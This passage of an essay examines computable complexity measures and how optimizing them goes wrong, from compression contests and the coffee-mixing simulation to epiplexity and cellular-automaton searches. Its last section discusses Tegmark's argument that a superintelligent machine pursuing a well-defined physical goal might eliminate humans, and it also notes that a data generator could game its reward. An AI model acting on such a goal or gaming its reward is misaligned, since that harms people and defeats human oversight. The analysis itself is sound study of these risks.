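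The score now depends on which decoders are allowed. With a key as long as the message, any string can decode into any text of the same length. The key, called a one-time pad, just marks which bits to flip, so a million coin flips would count as an encrypted part of *Middlemarch*. Limiting the key to 256 bits prevents this, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and almost no million-bit strings are English. Whoever defines the score also has to decide whether an encrypted archive still counts after its owner has lost the key.

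Compression contests have had to settle similar questions. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which uses language models to compress text, notes that the compressed size should, strictly speaking, include the model's parameters, because nobody can recover the text without them. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the Wikipedia extract. The same model would add relatively little to the compressed size of a collection of many thousands of gigabytes, so the score also depends on how much text the model is used to compress.

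The Hutter Prize counts the decompressor's size toward an entry's total size and limits entries to 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours of running time. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, adds that entries can't use graphics processors or a network. The rules also forbid decompressors that secretly receive outside information. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* limited decompressors to one megabyte and tested them partly on hidden files, so entrants couldn't build those files into their programs.

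These rules work because the organizers choose the files. Someone trying to maximize a score can also choose the message, and could pair it with a decoder that ignores the message and prints whatever scores highest. For statistical complexity, that decoder could be the one-line program that prints a 1 after every million or so zeros.

Even a legitimate decoder can make noise score well. In the four-letter code above, a long series of coin flips decodes into letters with about the right frequencies. An ideal code for English would likewise turn coin flips into typical English that nobody wrote. With a good enough decoder, random bits would therefore score about as high as the compressed library. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) demonstrates the link between compression and generation by using compressors to generate new sequences, favoring continuations that add little to the compressed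 length. It cautions that good compression doesn't guarantee good samples, although better prediction has often led to better samples in practice.

The decoder's running time also needs a limit, especially if the measure is logical depth. Otherwise, the 5,000-bit program for the chain of a trillion hashes would get credit for its output before anyone had run it, and anyone could create enormous depth in the few minutes it takes to write such a program. The Hutter Prize's 50-hour limit would still allow this, since the chain takes about a day to compute. A limit of a few minutes would exclude it, along with slow decompressors, including some that recover ordinary text from very small files.

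## Computable versions and what happens when they are optimized

No program can calculate logical depth, effective complexity or sophistication for every string, so anyone who wants to raise one of these scores needs a computable substitute. Researchers have used compressed file sizes and, more recently, the training records of neural networks.

### Some top-scoring string has a short description

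The following argument applies standard facts about Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't come from the literature on these measures. Suppose a program can calculate some score for every string of n bits. A slightly longer program can go through all 2ⁿ strings in alphabetical order, calculate their scores and print the first string with the highest one. It needs only the scoring program, the number n and a few instructions for the search, so

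K(first top string) ≤ length of the scoring program + about log₂ n + a constant.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule behind this as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Applying a program f to x adds at most the program's length plus a constant to the length of the shortest description.

For strings of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. If the scoring program has 10,000 bits, some top-scoring string has a description only about 1 percent as long as the string, and its sophistication can't be much above 10,000 bits. The string built by elimination has a sophistication of about 990,000 bits, so it is never the first maximizer of a score that such a short program can calculate.

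When several strings tie for the top score, the argument covers only one of them. Suppose the score is h(1 − h), with h calculated from the share of 1s in the string. Every million-bit string with about 110,000 ones has the top score. Nearly all of them take about half a million bits to describe, but the first in alphabetical order is just 890,000 zeros followed by 110,000 ones.

The string's short description doesn't make it quick to find, because the search has to go through 2^1,000,000 candidates. The string doesn't have to look repetitive either. If the score is the file size after compression with gzip, a common compression program, the first maximizer is a string that gzip can't shorten. Yet for long enough strings, a program that contains gzip and runs the search is far shorter than the string it prints. The bound on description length is useless when the scoring program is longer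 than the string, as it might be for a neural network with billions of trained weights.

The argument does not apply to uncomputable measures, because the search needs a program that computes the score and none exists. For Kolmogorov complexity, the search would be the contradictory program from the first section, a short program that prints a string no short program can print.

### Cream in coffee

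Dehghani notes that researchers often use compression programs as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, despite the programs' known limits. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) uses this approach to study Carroll's puzzle about why closed systems become interesting and then dull. The simulation models a cup of coffee as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half, and lets the two mix at random.

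Their score, apparent complexity, is the compressed size of a blurred picture of the grid. They replaced each cell with the average of the square around it, sorted the averages into three categories (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. They estimated entropy from the compressed size of the unblurred grid. Blurring removes fine-grained randomness, so the fully mixed cup should score low, as should the separated one.

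The simulation used two mixing rules. In the interacting version, a cell holds either cream or coffee, and at each step one pair of differing neighbors swaps places. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell. Under both rules, entropy rose while apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak in apparent complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length.

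Part of this rise came from sorting the averages into categories. When cream fades gradually into coffee, some row of the picture lies at the boundary between two categories. Tiny fluctuations put each of its cells in one category or the other effectively at random, and the compressor has to record the result. To reduce this effect, Aaronson and colleagues used seven categories and changed any cell within one category of its row's most common value to that value. The score then stayed low throughout for the non-interacting cup but still peaked for the interacting one.

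They could also prove that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. The expected amount of cream at any point depends only on its row and on the time, and large enough blocks of cells rarely stray far from the expected amount. Anyone who knows the grid's side n and the number of steps t can therefore calculate the whole blurred picture, apart from small errors that the adjustment removes. This limits its Kolmogorov complexity to

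log₂ n + log₂ t + a constant.

For a grid with a side of 1,000 cells after a million steps, that is about 30 bits plus the constant.

A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in the experimental part. In a blog post with the same title, Aaronson explains that a 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett rules out high apparent complexity in the interacting cup as well. The peak was probably a remnant of the boundary effect, which had been only partly removed. The online version of the paper is still the one from 27 May 2014, before the correction.

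Aaronson thinks the team chose a bad example, and that the general idea and the measure are unaffected. That is fair, but the paper still has no system whose score has been shown to rise and fall. He suggests trying a tendril of cream whose tip wanders at random through the coffee and leaves a trail. In the comments, he says the Ising model near its transition temperature almost certainly has high apparent complexity, though he is judging from a picture.

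Aaronson and colleagues mention that, for reasonable kinds of blurring, people can easily generate images with high apparent complexity. One way is to divide the grid into blocks a little larger than the blur and flip a coin for each block to fill it with cream or coffee. The blur removes noise in single cells but leaves these blocks visible, so the compressor has to record every flip, and the image scores high even though it is only coarse noise.

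One of Aaronson's readers proposed a different score, n/(n − 2K), with the size of gzip's output in place of K. Aaronson replied that n/2 random bits followed by n/2 zeros would maximize this score, possibly making it infinite, and that slightly more randomness would make it negative.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. It is the model's share of a two-part code with a time limit. A model here is a program P that can do two things within T steps. It can calculate the probability of any given string, and it can generate strings with those probabilities. For a data source X, the best model is the one with the smallest total

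|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Epiplexity is the length |P| of the best model. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the detail that remains unpredictable within the time limit.

As with effective complexity, coin flips and the sequence 01 repeated both score low, because a very short model is enough for each.

Epiplexity is also low for pseudorandom data, an advantage over measures that ignore computing time. The million-bit output of the generator in the previous section has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, the length of its key, but a model without time to try all the keys can only treat it as coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output and the epiplexity is almost constant.

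Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not have the same effect, because the generator and its key form a short, fast program that prints the file. The chain of a trillion hashes should also have low epiplexity, because it looks like noise to an observer without time to compute it, and an observer with enough time can use the 5,000-bit program.

#### Simple rules with a high score

A source can have a very short description and still have high epiplexity, if running the short description takes longer than the limit allows. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells that update by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state after 48 steps from a random starting state:

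| Rule | Behavior | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

Each rule takes only eight bits to write down. A model that can't simulate all 48 steps of rule 54 has to learn which patterns occur and what happens when they meet, and that takes more bits than the rule.

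The structure can also vanish when the observer gets more time. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final state directly with models that worked through the intermediate states. As the computing budget grew, the direct models learned more patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better, probably because they had learned the simple rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets.

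#### Reading structure off a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler method uses the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data (a token) with the network before training on it. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. The area is zero for random data because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data because the loss falls at once. Finzi and colleagues compare this area to excess entropy, the corresponding area for an observer with unlimited computing time.

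This estimate is not a strict bound on the length of the model. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on data generated by a "teacher" network and counts the bits needed to specify those data to someone who has the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

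By these estimates, English web text has more epiplexity than chess games, which have more than small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images is random detail, such as exact pixel values. Finzi and colleagues can prove only a much weaker result. If certain cryptographic functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, which is about 20 for a million bits. The proof doesn't identify any of these sources.

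#### Ways to raise the score

Withholding information can increase epiplexity. In one experiment, each example consisted of a table of transition probabilities for eight symbols, followed by a sequence generated from it. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the table was complete or entirely missing, because with a partial table the network had to learn both to read the table and to infer the missing part from the sequence.

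Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Chess games have higher epiplexity if the final position comes before the moves, because the network has to work out how the game could have reached that position. Networks trained on this order were better at judging which side was ahead than networks trained on the reverse order, and about equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness for any particular task.

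A hypothetical example, not from the paper, shows how the estimate could give a high score to data with nothing worth learning. Someone writes a million yes-or-no questions, chooses each answer by coin flip, and trains a large network on random draws from the list. The network starts with one bit of uncertainty about each answer and ends with almost none, because it has memorized the list. The area under the curve is at least about a million bits, all from coin flips. The exact definition might avoid this, because a short program could look up repeated questions earlier in the data and use one bit for each new answer. That program gives nearly the same total length but counts the answers as random detail. However, the exact definition could also count a book's vocabulary as random detail, as happened with effective complexity.

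### Searches for high scores

There is little evidence about what a determined search for high complexity would find. The best-documented case is a 2019 study of cellular automata by Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov. *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* tests several scores on the 256 simplest rules, looking for one that picks out automata with interesting behavior.

| Score | Highest-ranking rules |
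|---|---|
| Compressed size of the final state | Disordered ones |
| Overlap between an earlier and a later state | Ones that leave the row unchanged or shift it sideways |
| The same overlap, if compressed size also grew | Ones with structured but not repetitive patterns |

The overlap is the sum of the two states' sizes when compressed separately, divided by their size when compressed together. An exact copy takes almost no extra space, so a rule that never changes anything gets the best score.

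Light-cone complexity, which Shalizi and two coauthors proposed in 2004, has a similar weakness. It measures the information shared between the events that could have influenced a cell and the events the cell can influence. Aaronson and colleagues point out that fully mixed coffee would still score high if only one particle moved at each step, because the future would repeat nearly all the random details of the past.

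For two-dimensional grids, Cisneros and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each cell from its neighbors at one time step, then tested it on the same grid some steps later. The score is the network's error at the earlier step divided by its error at the later one. They designed it to be high when a fairly disordered grid contains local patterns that persist.

People guided this search at every stage. More than 99 percent of completely random rules produced only disorder, so Cisneros and colleagues changed how they drew the rules, which raised the share of interesting ones to about 10 percent. They labeled 500 rules by hand, 46 of them as interesting, and chose the formula partly because it matched these labels best. With the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and the top 100 included 41 of the 46. Because the labels helped choose the formula,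 this is weaker evidence than a test on new labels would be.

They then ranked 1,700 new rules with two cell states and 2,500 with three. Among the top 20 or 30, they found some rules with small moving patterns and others with cell-like structures that copied themselves. They selected the published examples by eye. The thesis *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes the score as an aid to identifying interesting systems, which is consistent with this use.

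A few thousand random rules are a tiny sample of the 2⁵¹² two-state rules of this kind, so ranking them is a weak test of a score. A stronger search might exploit the formula. For instance, if a grid contains some debris at the first moment and is empty at the second, the network's later error is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. Rules under which everything dies out at the right time could then outrank rules that produce moving patterns.

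The short-description argument is especially simple for these automata. Cisneros and colleagues note that the rule table, starting state, grid size and number of steps determine everything an automaton produces. A two-state rule takes 512 bits and the random 20 by 20 starting square takes 400. Any scene from such a run can therefore be described in about 900 bits, plus a short simulator, the grid size and the number of steps, although the grid has 65,536 cells.

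Searches based on epiplexity concern training data for language models. Finzi and colleagues reexamined a method that keeps shifting training toward the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. It led to higher estimated epiplexity and better results on seven test tasks than ordinary sampling did, though its designers hadn't aimed for either.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) explicitly optimizes for epiplexity. It trains one network to generate data for another, the learner. After each batch, the generator's reward is how much the learner's loss drops on a growing collection of generated data. Noise and trivial data should earn little, since neither produces a sustained drop in loss. But the collection includes the current batch, so a generator could earn some reward with arbitrary answers that the learner memorizes.

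### Would any definable optimum contain people?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, asks what goal one could give a machine much more intelligent than people. He worries that a goal such as making human life meaningful might turn out to be undefined once the machine understands the world better. Goals expressed in physical quantities would stay well defined, so he lists some quantities that a machine could try to maximize:

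- the share of matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for the number of future opportunities
- the machine's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness, if integrated information measures it

Tegmark also considers entropy and rejects it, because maximizing it leads to a uniform universe in which nothing happens. A complexity measure that peaks between order and randomness would rule out that result, but he doesn't discuss one.

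He doubts that any such goal would be desirable. He thinks humans are "a historical accident" and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with a rigorously defined goal could do better by eliminating them. He gives no proof, and the claim is too broad, because maximizing the share of matter in human form would keep humans, though it wouldn't ensure that they lived well. The claim is more plausible for goals that don't mention humans.

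The short-description argument gives it some support. If there are finitely many possible arrangements of matter and a short program can score them, some best arrangement has a short description. A short description is very unlikely to reproduce the enormous number of historical accidents in the present world, such as the differences between people's genomes. But a short description could describe a world with inhabitants of some kind, much as a 512-bit rule can produce moving patterns that nobody designed. If many arrangements tie for the best score, some of them could include people.

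Tegmark also points out that anyone setting a goal for the whole universe has to specify when it applies. Physics may have no well-defined end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier usually won't last. This is especially a problem for complexity measures that rise and then fall as a closed system mixes. If only the final state counts, every history of such a system scores low. Someone would have to decide whether to count the highest value, the average or the total over time, and each choice could favor a different history.
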